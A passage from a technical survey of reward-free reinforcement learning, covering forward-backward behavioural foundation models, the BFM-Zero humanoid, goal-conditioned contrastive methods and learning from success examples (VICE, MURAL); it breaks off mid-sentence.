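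Training needs no task reward. The agent draws random task vectors and adjusts F and B so that the predicted visits to s⁺ equal 1 if the next state is s⁺, or 0 otherwise, plus γ times the visits predicted from that next state. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues nevertheless call this "pseudo reward-free" in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), because each random vector stands for an arbitrary reward that the corresponding policy learns to maximise.

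When d is limited, the approximation can't be exact. Methods that fix the features first and then express rewards in terms of them have a different weakness, because some rewards can't be expressed well with those features. In a small test on a grid of four rooms, Di Ventura and colleagues found that the methods they compared had similar total errors, but the errors came from different sources.

F, B and the policies also depend on one another during training. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) presents a simpler version that learns F and B for the behaviour in the recorded data and derives new policies from them. Di Ventura and colleagues point out that predictions about a single recorded behaviour don't guarantee an optimal policy, even if the data cover every state.

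### BFM-Zero on a humanoid robot

In *BFM-Zero*, the largest physical demonstration discussed here, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one forward-backward model to control a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 controllable joints. They trained it in a simulator that varied the robot's weight, the friction of the floor and other physical details. The same model then ran on the real robot without further training.

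A user can give BFM-Zero a task as a target pose, a recorded movement or a reward function. For a pose, the task vector is B evaluated at that pose. A movement becomes a sequence of task vectors, each the sum of B over the next few moments of the recording. For a reward function r, the task vector is the average of r(s)B(s) over a sample of stored states.

With simple rewards for speed, wrist height or hip height, the real robot walked, raised its arms, sat and crouched. Combining two rewards made it walk backwards with its arms up. It also followed recorded dances, and when someone pulled it to the ground while it was holding a pose, it got up and returned to the pose. These tests show that the method works on real hardware, but they don't give a success rate, because Li and colleagues chose a few tasks and judged the results by eye.

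In simulation, rewards were the least reliable way to specify a task. Li and colleagues compared the model with an idealised version that had access to the simulator's full state and didn't have to handle varying physics. The practical model was about 2% worse at following movements and 11% worse at reaching poses, but 26% worse at maximising rewards. They attribute the larger gap for rewards partly to their use of sparse rewards, with which small mistakes matter more. The sample of states may also matter. For one of two rewards they examined closely, repeating the calculation with different samples occasionally produced a very poor policy.

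People also shaped the robot's behaviour before any user named a task. The policy maximises

F(s, a, z)ᵀz + λ_D × style + λ_R × penalties.

The style term favours movements that resemble a set of 40 human motion recordings, each several minutes long. The penalties are hand-written rewards for staying within the robot's physical limits, such as the range of its joints. Pretraining can therefore include hand-written rewards even when it has no task reward. The style term discourages movements that no person would make, even if a user's task calls for them, and Li and colleagues say that the range of behaviours depends on the recordings.

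When a task vector doesn't work well enough, the user can search for a better one without retraining the networks. With an extra 4 kg on its torso, the robot could not hold a one-legged pose for 5 seconds, but after a search it balanced for more than 15. The search needed another reward, which Li and colleagues wrote by hand. The robot received this reward when its right foot was more than 15 cm up and it touched nothing it shouldn't.

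### A good average fit can miss the goal

The step from reward to task vector can introduce an error even when the designer's reward is correct. Many of these models, which researchers call behavioural foundation models, choose the vector by least squares:

ẑ = the z that minimises the average of (φ(s)ᵀz − r(s))²,

where φ(s) is a list of learned features. For forward-backward models, the average of r(s)B(s) amounts to the same thing if training keeps the outputs of B uncorrelated and on the same scale. The policy then pursues the fitted reward φ(s)ᵀẑ, not the one the designer wrote.

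Suppose 990 of 1,000 sampled states have a reward of 0 and the 10 goal states have a reward of 1. If the features can't reproduce these rewards exactly, one fit might predict 0 everywhere, with an average squared error of 0.01. Another might predict 1 at the goal and 0.2 everywhere else, with an average squared error of about 0.04. Least squares selects the first, which gives the agent no reason to go anywhere, even though the second would lead it to the goal.

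Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, analyse this mismatch. They prove that the loss in return is at most

‖ΔM‖₁ × ‖Δr‖_∞,

where Δr is the difference between the fitted and the true reward, and ΔM is the difference between the states that the two best policies visit. The loss is zero if either factor is zero, so a badly fitted reward does no harm as long as it sends the agent to the right places. Least squares works only on the first difference.

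Their method, BLS, starts from the least-squares vector and adjusts it. It divides the sampled states into high-reward and low-reward groups, then raises the lowest fitted rewards in the high-reward group and lowers the highest in the low-reward group. Another term keeps the fitted rewards close to the original fit. The adjustment takes about a second.

On nine simulated navigation and manipulation domains, BLS raised the average success rate of a forward-backward model from 40.8% to 44.8%. With features from TD-JEPA, a method that learns by predicting its own future representations, BLS raised the rate from 32.6% to 45.3%. The gains were mostly smaller when the agent saw only images, and some individual results got worse.

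Larger representations did not solve the problem. When Tu and colleagues increased the number of features from 50 to 500 in one maze, the success rate fell from 74.3% to 9.2% with least squares, but only from 87.7% to 79.6% with BLS.

BLS gives the designer two more choices. One is the reward threshold that separates the groups, though results on one benchmark improved across a wide range of thresholds. The other is how closely to follow the original fit. Following it loosely worked better for sparse rewards, and following it closely worked better for dense ones.

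Another option is to change the features. Nakshbandi, An and Du (2026) note in *Sparse-TD-JEPA* that in sparse tasks, fewer than 1% of the recorded steps have a nonzero reward. With so few examples, least squares gives weight to features that only happen to coincide with the reward, and the fitted reward spreads over states far from the goal. They added a training penalty that makes each state activate fewer features, and average success on the same benchmark rose from 38.0% to 48.4%. Their TD-JEPA baseline scores higher than the one Tu and colleagues report, so these numbers don't show which remedy works better.

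### When nobody can score the states in advance

All these calculations assume that someone can attach a reward to a sample of stored states. A program can do this in a simulator, but Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, point out that some rewards appear only through interaction, such as electricity prices and direct feedback from a user. If the cabinet's owner says "good" only when the middle drawer is open, the robot has to open that drawer at least once to find out what the owner wants. The robot then has to explore again, even though it already knows how to open every drawer.

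Bagot and colleagues use the pretrained policies to search for the reward. At each step, the agent updates its estimate ẑ of the task vector from the rewards seen so far, then picks the policy z that maximises

ψ(s, z)·ẑ + √β × uncertainty(ψ(s, z)).

ψ(s, z) predicts which features the agent will encounter under policy z. The first term is the return it expects if its estimate is right. The second is larger for policies that lead to features whose reward the agent has rarely observed. If each feature simply marks one region of the environment, the uncertainty about a region shrinks as the agent visits it more often, much as a novelty bonus does. But this agent can head straight for an unfamiliar region with a policy it has already learned.

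Bagot and colleagues have tested the method only on a 9 × 9 grid, as a proof of concept. They leave for future work a full bound on how much search the method needs. The method also depends on the pretrained features. If none of them distinguishes the middle drawer from the upper one, feedback cannot produce the right task vector.

If a program can score the stored states, a designer who sees the robot pull the wrong drawer can add a penalty and get a new policy almost immediately. This removes much of the work of trial and error, but someone still has to notice the mistake and specify the correction. Even a perfect planner would optimize the faulty rewards that people wrote for Hungry Thirsty.

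## How does an agent learn to reach a goal without being rewarded?

BFM-Zero's humanoid robot accepted poses, movements and reward functions as tasks. Goal-conditioned methods accept only a goal, such as a picture of the open drawer. The policy takes the goal as an input, so it can pursue many goals. Nobody has to write a reward function for any of them, although choosing a goal mathematically amounts to choosing a reward.

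### The reward implied by a goal

A goal-conditioned agent maximises ρ(g), the discounted occupancy of its goal g. Now suppose an ordinary agent earns 1 at every step it spends in g and 0 everywhere else. Its expected reward at step t is P(sₜ = g), the probability that it is in g at that step, so its expected return is

Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = g) = ρ(g) / (1 − γ).

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy, so a policy that maximises the occupancy also maximises the return. The objective implies the reward, even if the algorithm never calculates it.

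If an agent reaches the goal after 10 steps and stays there, with a discount factor of 0.99, its occupancy is

0.01 × (0.99¹⁰ + 0.99¹¹ + 0.99¹² + …) = 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

Reaching the goal after 50 steps and staying there gives 0.61, while passing through it at step 10 gives only 0.009. A user who specifies a goal is therefore also asking the agent to get there quickly and stay. The discount factor also determines how much risk is worthwhile. A 10-step route that works only half the time is worth about the same as a 79-step route that always works.

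Joint angles and positions vary continuously, so a robot has no chance of matching a goal exactly. An ordinary algorithm with a sparse reward therefore needs a person to choose a tolerance for how close counts as success, such as half a metre. The methods below define the implied reward as the probability density of reaching the goal at the next step. They don't need to calculate this density, so they can train without a tolerance, although researchers still use one to count successes.

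### What an agent can learn from a failed attempt

An agent that never reaches its goal never receives the implied reward. Hindsight Experience Replay (2017) lets an agent learn from attempts that end somewhere else. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with a robot that sets out from A to reach B but ends up at C.

Suppose this attempt took 30 actions. All 30 rewards are zero when the goal is B. Hindsight relabelling replaces B with C in a copy of the record, so the last action earns a reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then learn from the copy how to get from A to C. Every state along the way can also serve as a goal for the actions before it, so the attempt provides 30 + 29 + … + 1 = 465 pairs of an action and a state that followed it.

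None of these pairs shows how to reach B. The policy takes the goal as an input, so what it learns about reaching C may also help it reach B, but this is less likely if B is far from anywhere the robot has been.

Some methods use no rewards and train the policy to imitate relabelled attempts, so an attempt to reach B that ended at C becomes an example of how to reach C. Zhang and colleagues point out that this discards the evidence that the actions were a poor way to reach B. It can also reinforce bad habits, since the path to C may have been roundabout. Their method also imitates the actions as a way to reach C, but it lowers its estimate that they lead to B if C is far from B by a learned measure of similarity.

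### Telling true futures from unrelated states

Contrastive reinforcement learning also learns from states the agent happened to reach, but it turns the problem into one of classification. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced the approach. It uses two neural networks, or encoders. One turns a state and action into a list of numbers φ(s, a), and the other turns a goal into a list ψ(g) of the same length. The score for an action is their inner product:

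f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g).

Some later versions use the negative distance between the two lists instead. Researchers call the scoring model the critic and the policy the actor.

To train the critic, the algorithm picks a recorded state and action, then jumps ahead a random number of steps in the same episode. A jump of k steps has probability (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹, so the average jump is 100 steps if γ is 0.99. Each extra step multiplies the probability by γ, just as discounting does to the step's weight, so the algorithm samples each future state in proportion to its discounted occupancy.

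The algorithm mixes this true future g₁ with other states g₂, …, g_N, which followed other actions in the data. The critic has to pick out the true one. Its loss, known as InfoNCE, is

loss = −log [exp f(s, a, g₁) / Σ exp f(s, a, gⱼ)],

where the sum covers all N candidates. With four candidates and equal scores, the fraction is 1/4 and the loss is 1.39. If the true future scores 2 and the others score 0, the fraction rises to 0.71 and the loss falls to 0.34.

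The best possible critic can be worked out from probabilities. Let p(g | s, a) be the probability that g comes up as a future of this action, and p(g) the probability that it comes up as a future of any recorded action. If candidate i is the true future, the probability of drawing this particular set of candidates is

[p(gᵢ | s, a) / p(gᵢ)] × p(g₁)p(g₂)…p(g_N).

The product on the right is the same whichever candidate is the true one, so only the ratio in brackets matters. The probability that candidate i is the true future is its ratio divided by the sum of all the ratios. The loss is lowest when the fraction inside it equals this probability, which requires

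f(s, a, g) = log p(g | s, a) − log p(g) + c,

where c doesn't depend on which candidate is being scored.

Suppose an open middle drawer makes up 1% of future states in the data, but 20% of those that follow a pull on the handle. If we ignore c, pulling the handle scores log 20, or about 3.0. If folding the arm leads to the open drawer 0.5% of the time, it scores log 0.5, or about −0.7. Since p(g) is the same for both actions, the action with the higher score also has the higher occupancy of the goal. The actor learns to choose high-scoring actions, usually with a small bonus for variety.

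The constant c could differ between actions and mislead the actor, because adding the same amount to all of one action's scores leaves the loss unchanged. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, prevent this by adding a penalty on the size of the denominator. Park, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, reverse the critic's task, so that it identifies which state and action led to a given future. The leftover constant then depends only on the goal, so it can't affect which action the actor chooses.

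The critic's estimates describe the behaviour that produced the data, not the best possible behaviour. The agent therefore alternates between collecting new episodes and updating the critic and actor.

### A single distant goal

This derivation gives little reason to expect success on a goal the agent has never reached. The data contain no examples of it, so the critic's scores for that goal depend entirely on how the networks generalise. Researchers had usually given such agents easier goals to practise on, but Liu and colleagues told the agent to pursue one hard goal in every episode. They initially expected this to work poorly. They still trained the actor on many goals drawn from the agent's own experience.

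The method was tested on four simulated tasks: moving a block to another bin, putting a lid on a box and inserting a peg into a hole, all with a robot arm, and guiding a point through a spiral maze. The table shows the results of random actions alongside the average number of episodes before the method first succeeded, over five runs.

| Task | Successes with random actions | Episodes before first success |
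|---|---|---|
| Lid on box | 0 in 600,000 episodes | 3,197 |
| Block in bin | 0 in 600,000 episodes | 9,329 |
| Peg in hole | 0 in 600,000 episodes | 15,895 |
| Spiral maze | 0 in 400,000 episodes | 11,724 |

Well before it succeeded, the arm learned useful skills, first moving its hand around, then nudging and sliding the object, and then picking it up. It also tried things with no obvious connection to the goal, such as punching the lid so that it flipped over. As successes became more frequent, the arm visited fewer new positions. It also found different solutions in different runs. In one, it pushed the block against the wall of its bin and flicked it into the other bin, while in another it lifted the block and gently dropped it.

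The same algorithm did worse on all four tasks when people chose a range of easy, medium and hard goals for it to practise on. Liu and colleagues also tried RIS, which proposes its own subgoals, and three versions of SAC, a standard algorithm: one with a sparse reward, one with a sparse reward and hindsight relabelling, and one with a dense reward. Except for RIS in the maze, these methods rarely reached the goal. Other methods had already solved these tasks with dense rewards, so the failure of SAC with a dense reward is only limited evidence against reward engineering.

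When the researchers replaced the two separate encoders with one network that took the state, action and goal together, single-goal exploration no longer worked well. They could not explain why separate encoders mattered.

### Why the agent explores before it succeeds

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, propose an explanation based on how closely the agent's representation of a state resembles that of the goal:

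similarity(s) = ψ(s)ᵀψ(g).

Every representation is scaled to length 1, so the similarity lies between −1 and 1. The actor seeks out states with high similarity, and the critic lowers the similarity of states that the agent visits without finding the goal.

The argument about the actor assumes that the representation of an action equals the average representation of the states that follow it. The action's score is then

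φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g) = average of ψ(future state)ᵀψ(g).

This is the discounted sum of the similarities at all later steps, apart from a scale factor. The actor therefore behaves as if it earned a reward at every step for being in a state that resembles the goal. Unlike the reward for reaching the goal, this reward is available everywhere from the start. The assumption holds exactly in special cases, such as when recorded episodes have no states in common. If the representations are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, it holds apart from a positive factor, which doesn't affect the choice of action.

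A small example shows why the critic lowers the similarity. Suppose the goal's representation is (1, 0), and two visited states have the representations (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Both have a similarity of 0.8 to the goal. The critic has to tell the two states apart, and their shared first component doesn't help. Since each representation must have length 1, the critic can separate them further by moving them to (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both then have a similarity of 0 to the goal, so the actor stops heading for them and goes to places that still resemble the goal.

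Once the agent reaches the goal, the states along its route become examples of states that led there. Training then increases the learned similarity between those states and the goal, and the agent learns to follow the route again.

Bastankhah and colleagues prove that the similarity of unsuccessful states falls to zero with high probability under these conditions:

- The goal's representation stays fixed, and the goal never appears among the recorded future states.
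- All other representations start as the same multiple of the goal's representation plus independent random noise.
- The representations have many dimensions, and the algorithm rescales them to length 1 after every update.
- The training batches are large and the updates are small.

They acknowledge that these conditions often fail in practice. For example, an agent that explores a maze one room at a time adds the states of each new room after it has already changed those of earlier rooms. In their experiments, the similarity of visited states still fell when the agent kept pursuing one goal. When the agent pursued random goals, the similarity did not fall to zero, and the agent often got trapped in small areas. They also observed that similarity rose after a success, but could not prove that it always would.

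The effect doesn't require neural networks. The researchers built a simple version that stores 16 numbers for each state in a table and is given the outcome of every action in advance. They tried it in a four-room maze and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three positions. Before the agent first solved the puzzle, the states it visited most became less similar to the goal than other states, and afterwards they became more similar.

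When Bastankhah and colleagues replaced each state's compact 16-number representation with a table of separate similarity values for every pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience and still had a low success rate. One likely reason is that changing a state's 16 numbers affects its similarity to every other state, while changing an entry in the table affects only one pair.

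They also altered the representations directly. When they gave a patch of the maze the same representation as the goal, the agent was strongly attracted to the patch and often detoured through it, even when it went on to reach the real goal. Giving a room the opposite representation kept the agent away, which the researchers suggest could help with safety. These tests are good evidence that similarity between representations drives the behaviour. They also show that the agent can be drawn to a state that isn't the goal but has a similar representation.

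This kind of exploration is more selective than novelty-seeking. In a maze with a noisy television, the single-goal agent visited 36% of the state space, compared with 91% for an agent with an RND bonus. With an irrelevant extra dimension that the agent could control, the single-goal agent visited 40% and the RND agent 65%. In the ordinary maze, where wide coverage is useful, the single-goal agent visited 90% and the RND agent 82%.

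When the goal was impossible, the version without neural networks searched the whole maze and then wandered at random. The neural network agent that Liu and colleagues tested kept trying to reach the impossible goal, got stuck and left many states unexplored. Bastankhah and colleagues give no guarantee of how much experience the method needs, even when the agent can reach the goal.

### Networks with up to 1,024 layers

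Reinforcement learning usually uses networks of two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents with much deeper networks. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and an agent's score was the number of steps it spent near its goal.

| Simulated task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm pushes an object, easy version | 308 | 762 |
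| Four-legged robot in a big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid without a maze | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid in a U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |
| Humanoid in a big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of improving steadily. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked there upright. With 256 layers, it learned to vault over the wall in the U-shaped maze. Performance in this maze kept improving up to 1,024 layers, although the actor was limited to 512 because training became unstable when it was deeper.

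Deeper critics also represented the layout of a maze better. In one maze, the robot first has to move away from the goal to reach it. A critic with 4 layers gave high scores to places close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between, while a critic with 64 layers gave high scores along the actual route.

To test whether deep networks did better only because they collected better data, Wang and colleagues had one agent explore while a deep and a shallow network both learned from its experience. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the explorer used a deep network, but both did poorly when it used a shallow one. Depth therefore helped the agent both to explore and to learn from what it found.

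The improvement takes a lot of computing. Training the humanoid without a maze took about 1.5 hours with 4 layers and 11 hours with 64. In both humanoid mazes, SAC with a sparse reward learned faster at first, and the 64-layer contrastive agent eventually matched it but did not surpass it. Catching up in the U-shaped maze took 47 hours of training, compared with 3 for SAC. Extra layers also helped little or not at all when the contrastive agent learned from a fixed dataset. In two of three such tests, performance fell sharply as the network grew from 4 to 64 layers.

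### Several agents with one goal

*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to teams. Each agent sees only its own observations, but all pursue the same goal and share one policy network. The critic learns which shared outcomes tend to follow an individual agent's actions.

The main test was a set of battles based on the video game StarCraft II, where the goal was to reduce the enemies' total health to zero. In five standard battles, the contrastive teams reached win rates between 84% and 100%. Two common algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO, received a reward of 1 for winning and nothing otherwise. IPPO never won, while MAPPO reached a win rate of 36% in one battle and won none of the others. Each figure is the best win rate at any point in training, which favours methods whose performance fluctuates.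 The usual version of the benchmark also rewards damage to enemies, and Nimonkar and colleagues don't claim that their method would beat a well-engineered system with such a reward.

During training on one battle, the agents first fled to the edge of the map and died there, then learned to stand still and shoot. By 2 million steps, they had tried several strategies without winning once. Some runs progressed faster, since the average win rate in a separate five-run comparison was already 8% after 1 million steps.

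That comparison also tested how much of the success came from relabelling alone. After 8 million steps, the contrastive agents won 82% of battles. Agents that imitated relabelled episodes won 38%, and those that used a version of Hindsight Experience Replay won none. Contrastive agents with a single network instead of two encoders won 31%, which again suggests that separate encoders are important.

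The researchers had to choose enemy health as the part of the state that mattered. To check whether this choice gave their agents an unfair advantage, they used a complete state from an earlier episode as the goal, with the enemies' health set to zero. The agents did even better, although someone still had to know which values to change. Nimonkar and colleagues note that some tasks are hard to express as goals, and that two descriptions of the same goal can affect learning differently.

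A team of agents can also control a single robot, with one agent for each limb. A four-legged robot controlled this way spent 271 of 1,000 steps at its goal, slightly more than the 235 it spent there under a single contrastive agent. A humanoid spent only 3 steps at its goal with a team and 0.2 with a single agent, so neither version really solved that task.

### Less experience and longer tasks

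Contrastive agents still need a great deal of practice. Tangri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, report that in two simulated tasks, the standard method could not reliably push an object or pick it up and place it after a million steps. In the earlier single-goal experiments, the agent also needed roughly 2 million steps before its first success at the peg task.

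Tangri and colleagues reduce the practice an agent needs by building rotational symmetry into its networks. If the robot's state, its action and the goal all turn by 45 degrees, the critic's score stays the same and the actor's chosen movement turns with them. What the agent learns in one direction then applies in seven others. The method improved learning across their simulated manipulation tasks, but it relies on the task working the same way in every direction.

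Long tasks are a separate difficulty, which Park and colleagues address with C-Slerp, a 2026 method that creates intermediate goals from the representations the agent has already learned. All representations have length 1, so they lie on a sphere. In the simplest case, C-Slerp spaces intermediate goals evenly along the arc between the current state and the final goal. If the arc spans 90 degrees and the plan has two intermediate goals, they lie at 30 and 60 degrees. A change can be easier in one direction than in the other (knocking over a tower is easier than building one), so the full method also learns a rotation of the sphere.

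C-Slerp updates its plan regularly during an episode:

1. It estimates how many intermediate goals the remaining distance calls for.
2. It calculates their positions on the sphere, which takes no extra neural network.
3. It sends the actor towards the furthest one that the critic rates as reachable.

With this method, an agent learned to build a tower of eight cubes in a simulator, and a tower of five when it had to use a gripper. Two curiosity methods, ICM and RND, never completed the eight-cube tower in a billion steps. Agents with a fixed number of intermediate goals made little progress on the same tower, so the number had to adapt to the situation. C-Slerp also beat the other methods in two mazes where the agent had only one distant goal throughout training.

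Park and colleagues say that their method needs extensive interaction, which would be expensive on a physical robot. Their agents also received exact state information from the simulator, such as the cubes' positions. They have not yet tested C-Slerp with camera images or on real hardware.

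## Can examples of success replace a reward function?

A single picture of the goal can specify details that don't matter. Suppose a robot has to put a book on a shelf with two empty slots. An agent that tries to match a picture of the book in the left slot will carry it there even if the book starts beside the right one. A user can show that either slot is acceptable by supplying pictures of both outcomes. Most methods then train a success classifier on these pictures.

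### How VICE turns examples into a reward

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, a method that several later ones build on. VICE treats success as an event with some probability p at each step and uses log p as the reward. A state that is 90% likely to be a success earns −0.1, and one that is 1% likely earns −4.6.

Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so an agent that maximises the sum tries to make the event happen at every step. This suits balancing, but a book needs to reach the shelf only once. For such tasks, Fu and colleagues use a different rule:

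P(success from now on) = p + (1 − p) × P(success from the next step on).

With a 10% chance now and a 50% chance later, the total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The two rules lead to different behaviour. In a test with hand-written probabilities, a simulated runner came within 0.97 units of its target under the "at least once" rule and within 2.01 under the "every step" rule, although its average distance from the target was about the same under both.

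When nobody can write down p, VICE learns it as follows:

1. The user supplies examples of success.
2. The agent attempts the task with its current policy and records the states it visits.
3. A classifier trains to tell the user's examples from the recorded states.
4. The policy trains on a reward taken from the classifier.
5. The agent goes back to step 2 with the new policy.

The classifier has the form D = f/(f + π), where f is a learned score for the state and action, and π is the probability with which the policy picks that action. The reward is

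log D − log(1 − D) = log f − log π.

The first term favours success, and the second favours varied actions.

Using the policy's own states as negative examples protects the reward against exploitation. A simpler approach trains the classifier only once, on the examples of success and on states from random movement. Suppose this classifier has learned that a dark rectangle in the image means an open drawer, because random movement never produced one. A robot could then earn the full reward by holding its dark gripper in front of the camera. VICE would add those images to the negatives in the next round, which would lower their score.

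Successful attempts also join the negatives, which looks like a flaw. But with equal numbers of examples and negatives, the best possible classifier gives a state the score

share among examples / (share among examples + share among the policy's states).

If open drawers make up 20% of the examples and 1% of the policy's states, they score 0.95. Their score falls to 0.5 once the policy reaches them as often as they occur in the examples. That is still higher than the score of the gripper trick, which never occurs in the examples and so scores 0 as soon as the policy has tried it.

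Fu and colleagues compared VICE with both a classifier trained once and a sparse reward of 1 inside the goal region. The table shows the average final distance from the goal over five runs, under the "at least once" rule.

| Simulated task | Success examples | Classifier trained once | VICE | True sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged robot | 500 | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
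| Arm pushes an object, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The four-legged robot started 3 metres from its goal, and with the fixed classifier it ended up further away. In the pushing task, VICE also did about as well as a hand-written dense reward that used the object's exact position. VICE's advantage over the sparse reward is less certain for the four-legged robot, because results varied widely between runs.

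### Asking a person about the best-looking states

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, reduced the number of success images a user must supply from ten thousand to 80, and trained a physical robot arm from camera images. Their version of VICE reuses stored experience, so the robot needs less practice, and the user no longer has to supply actions with the examples. At regular intervals, a person also labels one of the robot's images to indicate whether the task is done.

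The robot asks a person about the image with the highest success score since its last question. Singh and colleagues found that this worked better than the common alternative of asking about the images the classifier is least sure of. The classifier mainly has to avoid false positives, because the policy is trained to reach high-scoring states and will reach those scored highly by mistake. If the person says the image shows success, the robot adds it to the examples. Otherwise nothing needs to change, since VICE already treats every visited state as a negative.

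They also smoothed the classifier by training it on blends of two images. A blend of 70% success image and 30% failure image gets the label 0.7, so the score rises gradually instead of jumping at a boundary.

The table shows success rates over ten trials. "Queries only" means a classifier that learns from the person's answers but doesn't use the policy's other states as negative examples.

| Task | Queries | Practice | VICE with queries | Queries only | VICE only | Classifier trained once |
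|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The person labelled at most 0.4% of the steps. Ten trials is a small sample, since a robot that succeeds 80% of the time would have about an 11% chance of passing all ten, but the gap between the full method and the fixed classifier is too large to be chance. On the bookshelf, the robot usually chose the nearest empty slot.

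For the cloth task, Singh and colleagues also tried a hand-written reward for moving the gripper close to its final position. The robot moved the gripper there in a straight line and left the box uncovered. A better reward would have to measure how the cloth lies, which is hard to program, but it is easy to take photographs of the cloth covering the box.

### Why an ordinary classifier can be a poor guide

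A classifier that correctly separates success from failure may still give the agent no useful reward signal. Li and colleagues show this in *MURAL* with a maze where the agent starts at the top left and all the examples of success are at the bottom right. A fully trained classifier can draw a sharp boundary anywhere between the two. Every state the agent has visited then scores close to zero, so the reward guides the agent no better than a sparse one.

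Stopping training early, or penalising large weights in the network, gives a smoother score. But the score then tends to follow straight-line distance, so a spot just across a wall from the goal scores almost as high as the goal. VICE agents got stuck in such spots.

MURAL instead asks how strongly the data rule out success in a given state. To find the reward for a state, it does the following:

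1. Add the state to the data with the label "success", fit the classifier, and note the probability a that it gives to success.
2. Add the state with the label "failure" instead, fit the classifier again, and note the probability b that it gives to failure.
3. Set the reward to a/(a + b).

This procedure is called conditional normalised maximum likelihood. If the state is unlike anything in the data, the classifier can fit either label easily, so both probabilities are close to 1 and the reward is close to 1/2. If the agent has visited the state often without success, one extra "success" label makes little difference, so a is small and the reward is low.

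The reward has an exact formula when each state has its own separate probability. Suppose a state appears N times among the agent's visits and G times among the examples. With an extra success, the best-fitting probability of success is

a = (G + 1)/(N + G + 1),

and with an extra failure, the best-fitting probability of failure is

b = (N + 1)/(N + G + 1).

The denominators cancel, which leaves

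a/(a + b) = (G + 1)/(N + G + 2).

For a state not among the examples, G = 0 and the reward is 1/(N + 2). The reward is 1/2 for a state the agent has never visited and 1/10 for one it has visited eight times. An ordinary classifier would give the second state 0/8, or zero. In this simple setting, MURAL's reward is therefore a novelty bonus based on visit counts, much like 1/n.

Success states start out with a higher reward. One that appears nine times among the examples earns 10/11 before the agent has reached it. After nine visits, the same formula gives it only 1/2, the same as an unvisited state that isn't among the examples. MURAL limits this decline by drawing equal numbers of examples and visited states when it fits the classifier.

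Unlike counts, a neural network gives similar scores to similar states. Unvisited states that resemble the examples therefore get higher rewards than other unvisited states, so the agent explores mostly in their direction. Li and colleagues tested this by scrambling the coordinates of a maze so that neighbouring cells no longer had similar coordinates. MURAL still solved the maze in most runs, as one would expect from the count formula, but it did better with the original coordinates.

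Fitting two classifiers took 15 to 21 seconds per state, or four to six hours for each round of 1,000 steps, which is far too slow. Li and colleagues use meta-learning to train a network that needs only one small update to fit a new label. This takes about 0.009 seconds per state, and a round takes 39 to 74 seconds, compared with 20 to 48 for an ordinary classifier.

They ran seven simulated tasks with 150 examples each: two mazes, three tasks for a robot arm (pushing a puck, lifting a ball and opening a door), a four-legged robot in a maze, and a robotic hand that repositions an object. The comparison methods were:

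- VICE, alone and with a novelty bonus
- two exploration methods that ignore the examples, one based on curiosity and one on how rarely the agent has seen a state
- a method that learns how many steps separate a state from the goal
- ordinary reinforcement learning with a sparse reward or with a reward for straight-line distance

MURAL learned faster than VICE and the learned-distance method, and often reached a higher success rate. It clearly beat the exploration methods and matched or beat the straight-line reward. In a maze, the straight-line reward is a weak example of a hand-written reward, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew the task well enough could probably write a better one.

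In another maze, the user's five examples were all on the left, while the right side held rewards that the examples did not show. The MURAL agent found those rewards and settled on them because they were closer, while the VICE agent went left and stayed there. Searching beyond the examples is useful when they are incomplete, but it may also lead the agent to try things the user doesn't want.

### Learning value from the examples directly

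Eysenbach and colleagues skip the separate reward with a method called recursive classification of examples. Their network C(s, a) is trained so that its odds, C/(1 − C), equal the discounted probability of success after an action. This probability follows a recursion:

P(success later) = (1 − γ) × P(success now) + γ × average P(success later, from the next step).

The user's examples supply the first term, with a label of 1 and a weight of 1 − γ in training. The agent's recorded steps supply the second term. If w is the network's current odds for the next step, the label for the present step is γw/(1 + γw). With γ = 0.99 and w = 0.5, the label is 0.33, which corresponds to odds of 0.495, or 0.99 × 0.5. Each step back from a success lowers the estimate slightly, and the estimates spread backwards from the examples until they reach the starting state. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this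 converges in an environment with a limited number of states.

The method received 200 examples of success for each of seven simulated manipulation tasks. On all seven, it did better than VICE and other methods that learn from examples or demonstrations. None of the other methods made any progress on picking an object out of a bin or hammering in a nail. Fewer examples were often enough, such as 20 for pushing an object and one for opening a drawer. With camera images, the agent learned to reach for objects of unfamiliar sizes and to clear an object off a table, but every method tested failed on image versions of the harder tasks.

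Removing the separate reward doesn't remove the assumption about where the examples came from. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a state s solves the task is

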